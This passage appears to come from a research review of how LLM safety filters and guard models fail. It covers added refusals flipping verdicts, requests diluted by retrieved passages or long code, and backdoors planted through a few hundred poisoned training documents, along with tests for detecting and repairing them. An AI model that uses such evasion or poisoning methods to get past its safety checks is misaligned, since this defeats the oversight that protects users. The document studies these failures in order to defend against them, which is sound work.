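Huang and colleagues' classifier was 96.5% accurate with 99.5% of the bytes deleted, compared with 98.9% for a classifier without deletion. At that deletion rate, the median file had a certificate for 137 bytes. At 99.9% deletion, accuracy fell to 83.7%. Huang and colleagues tuned the underlying classifiers to a false-positive rate of 0.5%, so the classifiers could not get a good result by flagging everything.

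A one-megabyte program still has about 5,000 bytes after 99.5% deletion. A 15-token prompt has three tokens left after 80% deletion, and often nobody could tell from those three whether the request was harmful. The figures for ordinary text come from Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, who fine-tuned a language model on randomly shortened texts from every class:

| Task | Average words | Words deleted | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with deletion | Median certified edits |
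|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

Spam detection lost almost no accuracy, perhaps because a spam email contains many clues and a few are enough to identify it. Accuracy on film reviews of about the same length fell by five points. Huang and colleagues suggest that a review's verdict can depend on a single word, such as "not". Harmful prompts are probably more like the reviews in this respect, and they can be much shorter. A certificate that covers two edits would also help little against 20 added tokens.

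One refinement is to delete a larger share of long texts than of short ones. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum deletion rate and raises it with length. With a minimum of 90% and an average length of 230 words, for example, it would leave about 23 words of any longer text. This method and a further optimised version increased the average number of certified edits by more than 50%, while accuracy on unaltered text dropped by at most about 2%. The simpler version keeps the rate at the minimum for texts shorter than average, so it adds nothing for a one-line prompt.

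Certificates that protect both verdicts have another problem. *RS-Del* gives the example "He likes cat", where replacing one word can reverse the meaning, so a classifier certified to keep its verdict after one edit must be wrong about at least one of the two versions. Paired counterfactuals create the same conflict for a safety filter. If a safe and a harmful prompt differ by one word, the filter cannot classify both correctly and also guarantee that changing one word never affects either verdict.

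A developer who still wants to use erased copies could choose them by meaning instead of by class. The developer would keep fragments of harmful prompts that annotators still consider harmful, and discard or relabel fragments of safe prompts that have become harmful. Both classes would then include incomplete texts, with labels that match their meaning. But someone would have to read the fragments, which Kumar and colleagues avoid by assuming that every fragment of a safe prompt is safe.

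## What does inserted text do to a filter's verdict?

Adding text to a prompt or an answer should change a filter's verdict only if it changes whether the content is harmful. Experiments with added refusals, exam questions, encyclopaedia passages and computer code show that verdicts often change even when the harmfulness does not. In some cases, the added feature occurred almost entirely in one class of the training data. In others, the filter had never seen inputs of that kind, or it combined evidence in a way that fails on long texts.

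### Refusals that occur only in safe answers

Many of the safe answers used to train output filters are refusals. *When Refusal Looks Safe* counts the refusals among safe and harmful answers to harmful prompts in two training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. Both sets label every answer for harm and for refusal. GR-Train is the training set for GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict.

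| | WildGuardMix, safe | WildGuardMix, harmful | GR-Train, safe | GR-Train, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,651 | 0 | 19,636 | 114 |
| Other answers | 2,294 | 8,341 | 2,833 | 20,491 |

No refusal in WildGuardMix is labeled harmful, and only 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train (0.6%) are. This labeling is probably right in most cases, because an answer that only refuses is harmless. But an answer can open with a refusal and then give harmful instructions, and the training data contain almost no examples of this.

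The simple classifier from the "write" example shows how strong the correlation is. In GR-Train, 87.4% of the safe answers are refusals, compared with 0.55% of the harmful ones, so a refusal adds

ln(0.0055 / 0.874) = −5.1

to the log-odds of harm. "Write" added only 1.79. In WildGuardMix the ratio is zero, and this classifier would call any answer with a refusal in it safe, whatever else the answer contained.

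### One added sentence

Feng and colleagues tested whether real filters behave this way by adding a one-sentence refusal to otherwise unchanged harmful answers. They used nine models and the 282 harmful answers in WildGuardMix's test set. For each answer, they tried three refusals at the start and counted a flip if at least one changed the verdict from harmful to safe. They repeated this with three control sentences that contain no refusal, including an irrelevant fact about geography.

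| Model | Training data | Flips with a refusal | Flips with a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | Not disclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Not disclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | Not disclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% |
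| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Not disclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

These are percentages of all the harmful answers, including those a filter had already missed. Before any refusal was added, WildGuard caught only 67% of the harmful answers, so the refusals reversed more than half of its correct verdicts on them. One of the three refusals alone produced the full 37.72%.

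The control sentences are needed because any added text can change a borderline verdict. For the larger Nemotron model, sentences that refuse nothing flipped almost as many verdicts as the refusals did, so its 5.57% does not show that it has a mild version of WildGuard's problem.

WildGuard seems to respond to the idea of refusing, not just to particular words. Inserting a fragment of one refusal flipped its verdict on 4.63% of the answers, and inserting the full sentence flipped 21.35%. Words from the same sentence that don't express a refusal flipped none. Refusals also flipped 19% of WildGuard's verdicts when inserted in the middle of an answer and 20% when inserted at the end. On the harmful answers in Aegis 2.0's test set, they flipped between 55% and 59% of verdicts, whether inserted at the start, middle or end.

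WildGuard gives a separate verdict on whether an answer is a refusal. When an added sentence flipped the harm verdict, the refusal verdict also changed 62% of the time, compared with 19% for the larger Qwen3Guard. A developer who looked only for answers newly classified as refusals would miss many of the failures.

### Does the training data explain the differences?

The results are consistent with lopsided training data causing the problem. WildGuard and GuardReasoner have high flip rates, while refusals barely change the verdicts of the two Nemotron models. Aegis 2.0 has more varied safe answers, including plain refusals and answers that offer other help, explain the danger or redirect the conversation, so a refusal is not the only sign of a safe answer.

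But comparing different models doesn't prove that the data caused the effect, because the models also differ in size, underlying language model and training method. Size seems to affect the flip rate. Both GuardReasoner models were trained on GR-Train, yet the smaller one's flip rate averaged 6.3 percentage points higher across two test sets and three positions. The gap was 7.5 points for Llama Guard 3 and 7.0 for Qwen3Guard.

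Feng and colleagues also give no count of the harmful answers in Aegis 2.0 that contain refusals, so it isn't clear whether varied safe answers protected the Nemotron models. Retraining WildGuard with refusals added to some of the harmful answers, and nothing else changed, would test this directly, but they did not retrain any model on altered data.

### Switching off parts of the filter

Feng and colleagues instead tried to repair the filters by disabling some of their internal components. They gave each attention head and neuron (small units inside the network) an on/off switch and left the weights unchanged. For most models, they used 300 examples in which a refusal had flipped the verdict and 150 ordinary ones. Training searched for a small set of components that reproduced the mistake, while the rest of the network kept giving the original verdicts. They then permanently disabled that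 set, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the components, depending on the model.

Across seven models, excluding the two from Nemotron, the average flip rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. WildGuard's rate fell from 37.72% to 2.85%, but that of GuardReasoner's smaller model was still 11.70%. Average F1 on unaltered answers barely changed, from 75.3 to 75.0. The repair also worked for refusals in the middle or at the end of answers, although its training examples had them only at the start.

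The researchers used the same three refusals to make and test the repair, so a refusal worded differently might still cause a flip rate above 3.44%. After the repair, some filters also flagged more answers overall. Llama Guard 3's smaller model caught 77% of the harmful answers, up from 64%, but its F1 fell slightly. Those figures imply that its false alarms roughly doubled, from about 79 to 168 of the 1,406 safe answers.

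A low flip rate can also hide a broken filter, because a filter that misses more harmful content has fewer correct verdicts to flip. Disabling only neurons in WildGuard reduced its flip rate at the start of answers to zero, but its recall for harmful content also fell from 67% to 30%.

### Text that comes late in the input

A model can also learn to use the position of text as a sign of an attack. In a prompt injection, the attacker's instruction often comes after the developer's, for example in a web page that the chatbot reads. Li and colleagues argue that attacks also tend to come late in the inputs used to train StruQ and SecAlign models, so these models learn to treat later text as suspicious. Li and colleagues do not report how often attacks appear at each position in the training data.

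To test the idea, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked for answers to both. The questions came from standard benchmarks. The largest was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The table shows how often each defended model gave no usable answer.

| Model | First MMLU question | Second MMLU question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
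| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Li and colleagues randomly paired questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, so the second question in each pair should not have been harder than the first. The models failed to answer 4% to 14% of the first questions and 34% to 74% of the second.

The prompt format partly explains the Llama results. It put the second question in a field meant for outside data, and StruQ and SecAlign both train a model not to follow instructions in that field. The system prompt asked for both answers, but ignoring the second question was close to what the defences are meant to do. The Mistral format put both questions in the user's own message, so the failures there are better evidence of an unwanted learned behaviour.

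Li and colleagues counted any response without a recognisable answer as a refusal. The defended models also wrote shorter responses than the originals, so some may have stopped after the first question. Stopping early would still be a failure, but it would not necessarily mean the model had treated the second question as an attack.

The original models left few questions unanswered, but according to the paper, they received the questions one at a time. A fairer follow-up test gave both the original Mistral and the StruQ version 173 prompts with five questions each. The original answered at about the same rate in every position, while the StruQ version's rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

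The study's trigger-word results show how such habits can go unnoticed. When asked whether prompts were injections, Llama 3 wrongly flagged 2.2% of ordinary safe prompts before defence training, 0.7% after StruQ and none after SecAlign. But both methods raised its error rate on the 113 safe prompts that contained attack words. Someone who tested only ordinary prompts would have concluded that the defences reduced false alarms. Mistral's error rates, however, rose on both kinds of prompt after StruQ and fell on both after SecAlign.

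Li and colleagues also report a control in which inserting an ordinary technical term instead of an attack word did not have the same effect. They give no figures, so readers cannot compare the two insertions as they can in the refusal study.

### Harmless documents around a request

Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's question before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A filter that checks the combined text has to judge a short request surrounded by reference material. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested how much the added documents affect a filter's verdict. They used three versions of Llama Guard and two general OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which they instructed to act as filters.

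Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages to harmful requests changed 10.9% of the filters' verdicts on average, with a range from 3% to 24% across the filters. On average, 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The test used 6,795 harmful requests from seven public datasets, and each filter judged every request with and without five passages of at least 1,000 characters.

When the test was repeated with 1,569 borderline safe prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, about 14% of the verdicts changed. This time only a third of the changes were new mistakes, and most corrected a false alarm. So the passages tended to push verdicts towards "safe", whether or not the request was harmful.

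She and colleagues suggest that filters associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or else fall back on "safe" when an input becomes complicated. They did not examine or change any training data, so the cause remains open. Their other tests do rule out some simple explanations:

- **Length.** A single passage was enough to change many verdicts, and adding more made little further difference for most of the filters.
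- **Relevance.** Random passages changed fewer input verdicts than relevant ones for three filters, and more for the other two.
- **Search method.** A different retrieval system reduced the number of changes, but many remained.

Adding the first passage also added the RAG template, which includes an instruction to answer from the documents. The study has no run that uses the template without documents, so some of the effect may come from the template.

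Output filters had a similar problem. Adding the passages to the user's question changed 8.4% of their verdicts, even though the answer stayed the same. The researchers read 150 of the changed cases and found that 64% were new mistakes.

Telling the filters to ignore the retrieved text reduced the number of changed verdicts for all five output filters and three of the five input filters. But for four of the input filters, a larger share of the remaining changes were mistakes.

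### Requests buried in long inputs

Some chatbots accept inputs much longer than one or two passages. Google DeepMind's probes for detecting cyberattack requests had to work on inputs of up to about a million tokens. Training on inputs that long takes a lot of compute, so Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short inputs and tested them on requests surrounded by large amounts of code. The safe long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

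How a probe combines its scores for individual tokens turned out to matter a great deal. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +5, and every token of ordinary code scores −1. The average is +5 for the request alone. With 900 tokens of code added, it is

(100 × 5 − 900 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.4

so the verdict changes to safe, although the request is still there. With 900,000 tokens of code, the request has almost no influence on the average.

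Using the highest token score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, and the scores are independent, a safe input of 100 tokens has a 0.01% chance of containing at least one such token, and a safe input of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

The results show both problems. An attention probe, in the table, learns how much weight to give each token in the average.

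| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short safe inputs flagged | Long safe inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Highest scores | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |

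The two attention probes are the clearest evidence in these studies that training data can cause or prevent this kind of failure. They have the same design, but adding long inputs to the training data reduced the share of long attacks missed from 87.88% to 1.34%. It also made training 22 times as expensive.

The probe in the last row works almost as well without long training inputs. It computes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest one. Distant code cannot dilute a harmful passage, and a single unusual token is less likely to trigger a false alarm.

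Length can also be a problem for language models prompted to act as filters. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of short attacks and 6% of long ones.

### Add the same things to both classes

A developer might respond to these failures by adding similar text to the training prompts. Suppose the developer has 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts and wants the filter to catch harmful requests surrounded by encyclopaedia text. The obvious step is to add a passage to 500 of the harmful prompts:

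| | Safe prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a passage | 0 | 500 |
| Without a passage | 1,000 | 500 |

This creates a new shortcut, because every training prompt with a passage is harmful. The filter could learn to flag anyone who pastes in an article and asks for a summary. It could also miss more plain harmful requests, since the absence of a passage now lowers the log-odds of harm by 0.69 (ln(0.5 / 1) = −0.69).

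Adding passages to 500 of the safe prompts as well fixes this. Every cell of the table then holds 500 prompts, and the presence of a passage no longer predicts the label.

The developer needs to make the same table for the length and position of the added text. If passages came before the harmful prompts and after the safe ones, both classes would contain added text equally often, but a filter could still tell them apart by its position, or by its length if one class got longer passages. The simplest solution is to draw passages, lengths and positions at random from the same lists for both classes, separately within each source dataset. Someone should also check that the additions have not changed the request in any prompt.

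WildGuardMix follows this rule for jailbreak tactics, which appear in similar numbers of safe and harmful prompts, but not for refusals. Kumar and colleagues also broke the rule when they added copies with missing words only to the safe class. Someone who tampers with training data can break it on purpose.

Making refusals equally common in safe and harmful answers would be a mistake, because a refusal is evidence that an answer is safe. Refusals make up 82% of the safe answers to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, and putting one in 82% of the harmful answers would remove that evidence. The filter only needs enough harmful answers with refusals to learn that a refusal does not guarantee a safe answer. The number needed is unknown, but the 114 such answers in GR-Train did not bring GuardReasoner's flip rates down to those of the control sentences.

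## What if someone tampers with the training data?

Poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data to change what a model learns. The tamperer creates a shortcut by making some feature occur with the wrong label. A feature that occurs only in prompts labelled safe counts as very strong evidence of safety, by the same arithmetic as in the "write" example, whether it got there accidentally or deliberately.

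An accidental shortcut, such as WildGuard's reliance on refusals, often involves a common feature, so testers have a fair chance of finding the mistakes it causes. Someone who tampers with the training data can instead plant a shortcut, called a backdoor, that depends on a feature ordinary users almost never produce. The filter then behaves normally until someone uses that feature.

### Why accuracy tests miss it

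The clearest figures come from classifiers of offensive language, which are closely related to safety filters. In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained such classifiers on 11,916 examples from OLID, a public dataset. They tampered with 20% of the training data in three ways and trained a separate classifier for each.

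| Planted feature | Accuracy on ordinary examples | Altered offensive examples passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | – |
| Added words | 84.7% | 99.9% |
| An added sentence | 83.7% | 100.0% |
| A sentence structure | 83.5% | 99.9% |

Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked a tampered classifier over the clean one.

Splitting the data at random can make tampering harder to detect. If the tampered examples were in the data before the split, some of them end up in the test set with the same wrong labels, so the filter's mistakes on them count as correct. Test data from another source avoids this problem but will rarely contain the planted feature. If one in 10,000 harmful test prompts contains it, missing that prompt lowers recall by only 0.01 percentage points.

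### A number of documents, not a percentage

Larger language models train on more text, so a fixed number of tampered documents makes up a smaller share of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether this makes larger models harder to poison. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study with researchers from Oxford and ETH Zurich.

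The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 tampered documents into each training set and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

The planted effect was harmless and made the model write gibberish after a certain phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

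The training rule for a linear probe may explain why extra clean data gives so little protection. If a phrase occurs only in tampered examples, clean examples never correct its weight, however many there are. Language models are much more complicated, and Souly and colleagues do not establish the cause. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include tampered examples.

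They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a planted phrase. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly affected the success rate, which depended mainly on the number of tampered examples. The result is therefore not limited to gibberish, but none of these models was a safety filter, so 250 may not be the number that would compromise one. The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later safety training that chatbots normally receive.

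Anthropic adds in its summary that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen material into the training data, rather than writing enough of it.

### Tampering with filters themselves

Two studies poisoned safety filters directly. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied language models trained to judge text, including some that judge whether a prompt is toxic. With 10% of their training data tampered with, the toxicity judges passed toxic prompts as safe 83% of the time according to the main text, or 89% according to the abstract. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that automated pipelines that generate training examples for safety filters are vulnerable to tampering.

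### ToxScreen: searching a finished model

Someone who downloads a filter usually can't inspect its training data. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) examines what they could still find out. Its auditor has the model's weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or untampered copy, and doesn't know whether the model was tampered with.

The benchmark contains about 800 tampered models, built from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The tampering had one of four objectives:

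- to stop the model refusing harmful requests
- to make its answers strongly negative in tone
- to make it write negatively about one particular person
- to make it label harmful prompts as safe

For the last of these, the researchers told the chat models to answer only "safe" or "unsafe" and fine-tuned them on examples, much as one would build a guard model. The table shows how often the version of each model that was tampered with most successfully labelled harmful prompts as safe.

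| Model | Without the planted feature | With the planted feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 1% | 100% |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 14% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1% | 15% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 8% | 96% |

Misclassification was the easiest objective to plant overall, though it largely failed on Llama 3.1. Tampering was hard to detect from general ability, since the tampered models' average accuracy across four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' average. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, changed by up to 10%, but the paper plots these changes only for the three objectives other than misclassification, so a filter's developer can't rely on them as a warning sign.

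Hughes and colleagues scored detectors on whether they recovered the planted feature itself. The most successful detector simply added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted one, to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted token came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, objective and planted feature, and in the top three in 17. Three searches were more sophisticated, using gradients to build a suspicious string step by step, but they never found the planted token and instead produced strings that broke the model's safety training in general.

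The look-up had a large advantage because the researchers had put the answer in the list. An auditor could cover single tokens by trying a model's whole vocabulary, but covering longer phrases takes far more runs. Testing 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs of the model, and testing every ordered pair of those tokens on the same prompts would take about 86 billion.

False leads were also common. For the Qwen3 classifier, 97% of the random candidates changed the verdict too, so ranking first did not set the planted token apart. The strongest Qwen3 version in the table mislabelled only 1% of harmful prompts when nothing was added. If both figures describe the same version, it had learned to react to almost any added token. For the OLMo classifier, the planted token ranked 23rd. An auditor would have good reason to reject either model, but would not know whether someone had tampered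 with it or just trained it badly.

A second measurement helped sort the candidates by estimating how much a phrase weakens the link between the input and the parameters behind a behaviour such as refusing. Planted features weakened this link more than most false leads did, so a cut-off removed most false leads and kept nearly all the planted features. But the paper gives a cut-off of 0.70 in its method and uses 0.80 in its results, so the separation needs checking on models that were not used to choose the cut-off.

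### Testing words before training

A developer who has the training data is in a better position than ToxScreen's auditor. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the tampered examples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model.

He et al. used the z-test from *Competency Problems* for this. They scored every word and grammatical pattern by how strongly it was linked to a label, then deleted all training examples that contained the extreme outliers. On the offensive-language data, this cut the average success rate of the three attacks from 99.9% to 43.1%.

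By comparison, a classifier trained on untampered data passed 43.4% of the same altered examples because of ordinary mistakes, so the defence removed essentially all of the effect of the tampering. It also discarded between 15% and 29% of the clean examples, with no loss of accuracy.

The test did worse on a dataset of news topics. It found over 92% of the examples with a planted sentence structure, but the few it missed were enough for the attack to succeed 99.5% of the time. This fits the finding that the number of tampered examples matters more than their share. The test also assumes that the model was clean before fine-tuning, and it can only find the kinds of features it counts.

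Planted words may be harder to detect in training data for prompt filters than in data for offensive language, because they would have to stand out against strong accidental correlations already in the data. For example, harmful answers almost never contain refusals. Deleting every example with an extreme feature could also remove thousands of legitimate ones. Using the ranking to choose examples for someone to read would probably be safer.

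### Comparison with trusted data

A developer could also train a second filter only on data of known origin and look for prompts on which the two disagree. The filters will agree if none of the prompts contains the planted feature, so the comparison would have to include prompts with many different additions, as in ToxScreen's look-up. Hughes and colleagues trained clean versions of their models as controls, and these showed no outlier comparable to the planted token. But they used the clean versions only to check the experiment and did not give their auditor access to them.

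The closest test of this idea as a defence comes from He and colleagues, who included a method called DAN (unrelated to the jailbreak collection) for comparison. DAN compares a model's internal representations of the training examples with those of a small set of trusted examples. On the offensive-language data it did almost as well as the word test, and attacks succeeded 44.2% of the time on average. However, DAN only worked well when a lot of the training data had been tampered with. When 1% of the training data in a set of question-and-answer pairs contained a planted sentence structure, the attack succeeded 87.1% of the time with no defence, 83.8% with DAN and 4.4% with the word test alone.

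A trusted model might also help repair a tampered one. Tong and colleagues averaged the weights of two tampered judges, each trained for a different kind of grading, and the attack's success fell to nearly zero. These judges graded the quality of answers, so the result does not show that averaging would repair a toxicity judge.

### Reading the examples

Human reviewers can miss tampering when they read only a sample of the data. Suppose 250 of the 86,759 rows in a dataset the size of WildGuardMix have been tampered with. Someone who reads 1,000 random rows will see about three tampered rows on average, and has a 94% chance of seeing at least one. But they may not recognise the tampering, because a harmful prompt with a "safe" label looks like an ordinary labelling mistake, and three such mistakes in 1,000 rows would not surprise anyone.

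The evidence on safety filters concerns automated review. Huang, Chang and colleagues had a language model screen incoming examples before a pipeline used them to generate training data for Llama Guard 4. The screening model wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean examples and missed 10.3% of the tampered ones. For one kind of tampering, it missed 24.1%. They did not compare the model with human reviewers.

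They also replaced the model that generates the examples with one trained to resist this kind of tampering. They tried this in one case, against an attack meant to make the filter flag harmless questions on a particular subject. The false-positive rate on that subject was 98% with the ordinary generator and 0% with the resistant one. The researchers tested both defences only against fixed attacks, and they expect an attacker who adapts to the defence to do better.

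### Repair or retrain

Removing a backdoor after training is less dependable. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the tampered examples had been mixed into the training data. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) warns that training against red-team attacks can hide planted behaviour without removing it. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) calls effective removal from deployed models an unsolved problem.

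Filtering a tampered chatbot's answers is only a partial remedy. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026), Llama Guard checked the answers of a chat model trained on 500 tampered examples. It reduced the success rate of one attack from 84% to 57%, a second from 66% to 50%, and a third from 87% to only 86%. The researchers also tried two kinds of further training on human preferences. DPO left all three rates within about four points of their original values. Reinforcement learning guided by a model that scores answers for safety reduced them to 51%, 49% and 77%.

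A developer who can identify the tampered examples can retrain the filter without them instead of trying to repair it. Provenance records make the examples easier to identify by listing where each one came from, who or what labelled it, and when it entered the pool. They would also let a developer limit how many examples any one contributor supplies, which matters if a few hundred can be enough to compromise the filter. A digital fingerprint of each file would reveal later changes, which is useful because, as Tong and colleagues point out, a dataset that was clean when published may not stay clean.

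None of the experiments above measures how much such records help, for safety filters or any other model. Records can't reveal that a trusted contributor supplied bad examples, though they can show which other examples came from the same person.

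## How can the choice of test data make a filter look better than it is?

Developers usually test a filter by pooling their source datasets, shuffling the prompts and keeping some back for testing. Every source then appears in both the training and the test data. A filter that has learned to recognise the sources does well on such a test because the Enron emails, for example, are harmless in both sets.

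Fomin's pool contains about 105,000 prompts from 18 sources, and most of the prompts come from sources with only one label. Suppose a filter could identify the source of every prompt but used no other information. By a rough calculation from Fomin's counts, it would be right on 90% of the prompts if it always chose the more common label in the source. If it instead scored each prompt by the malicious share of its source, its AUC would be about 0.97. Papers on detecting attacks often report an AUC above 0.99 on a random split, which is only a little higher than a filter could reach from the source alone.

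### The held-out-source test

Fomin borrowed a better test from research on how models cope with unfamiliar data. After he merged two very similar sources, the pool had 17, and the procedure went as follows:

1. Set one source aside completely.
2. Train a new filter on the other 16.
3. Run it on every prompt in the source set aside.
4. Repeat this for each source, which takes 17 separately trained filters.
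5. Report the accuracy on each source, and pool all the scores to calculate one AUC.

A filter's accuracy equals its recall on a source with only malicious prompts, and 100% minus its false-positive rate on a source with only benign prompts.

The filters were linear probes on the last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's message. Fomin first tested them by cross-validation, which splits the whole pool at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The AUC was 0.996, and it was 0.997 on official test sets from six of the sources. It fell to 0.912 in the held-out-source test, where the probes ranked 8.8% of malicious-benign pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.4% in cross-validation.

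Fomin found the same pattern with three other models:

| Model under the probe | AUC, random split | AUC, held-out source | Reported gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The last two AUCs differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

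These models score almost the same on the random split, but on the held-out-source test the Qwen models differ from the other two by at least 6.7 points.

The pooled AUC compares scores from 17 different probes. If one probe's scores run low overall, its malicious prompts will rank below another probe's benign ones, even if each probe separates its own source well. Some of the gap may therefore come from inconsistent scales rather than worse detection.

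### Results by source

Measuring accuracy on each source separately avoids the pooling problem, though the result depends on the threshold, which was 0.5 throughout. Six sources have an official test set, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each one when it was included in training and when it was held out.

| Source | Share malicious | Accuracy, familiar source | Accuracy, held out | Gap, points |
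|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |

For each source, the two accuracy columns use different prompts, so small gaps between them mean little, especially for Deepset, whose test set has only 116 prompts.

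The Enron result shows how a random split can hide false positives. A probe trained on some Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of new ones, while a probe trained without any wrongly flagged 17.4%. This is probably because most of the other emails in the pool come from two collections of attacks, LLMail and BIPIA. Without Enron, the training data has few examples of harmless emails.

Results on the other sources varied just as much. Held-out probes caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. On InjecAgent, a set of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. A single average would be a poor predictor of how any of these probes would perform on another unfamiliar source.

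When Fomin replaced the linear probe on Llama with a more flexible classifier, a small neural network, the held-out AUC dropped to 0.841.

### Do shortcuts explain the gap?

The activations contain enough information to identify a prompt's source. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the source of each prompt, and it was right 89.1% of the time on the activations that the probes used and 96.6% of the time on a different representation of the activations. Guessing among the 18 sources would be right 5.6% of the time.

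That representation comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number is called a feature, and ideally each feature responds to one recognisable idea, such as role-play. Fomin trained probes on these features too, and measured how much each feature's weight depended on any one source:

rⱼ = minimum over all sources *i* of ( wⱼ without source *i* / wⱼ )

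Here wⱼ is the weight of feature *j* in a probe trained on all sources, and the numerator is its weight when source *i* is left out. Fomin calls r the coefficient retention. If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 0.3 when Mosscap is left out, and about 1.9 when any other single source is left out, its retention is 0.3 / 2.0, or 0.15. A negative value means the weight changed sign.

He counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was at most 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 counted as shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

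Six of the 14 features on Llama were active much more often in malicious prompts than in benign ones, so they looked like good evidence of an attack. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset. Counting how often features occur with each label would not have exposed these six.

But low retention does not prove that a feature is a shortcut. Mosscap and the small set merged with it supply the pool's password-extraction attacks. A feature that correctly detects such attacks would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, because it would do little to help the probe classify the remaining data. Fomin traced six of the flagged features to Mosscap, but retention alone can't show whether they respond to Mosscap's fixed system prompt or to the attempts to get a password.

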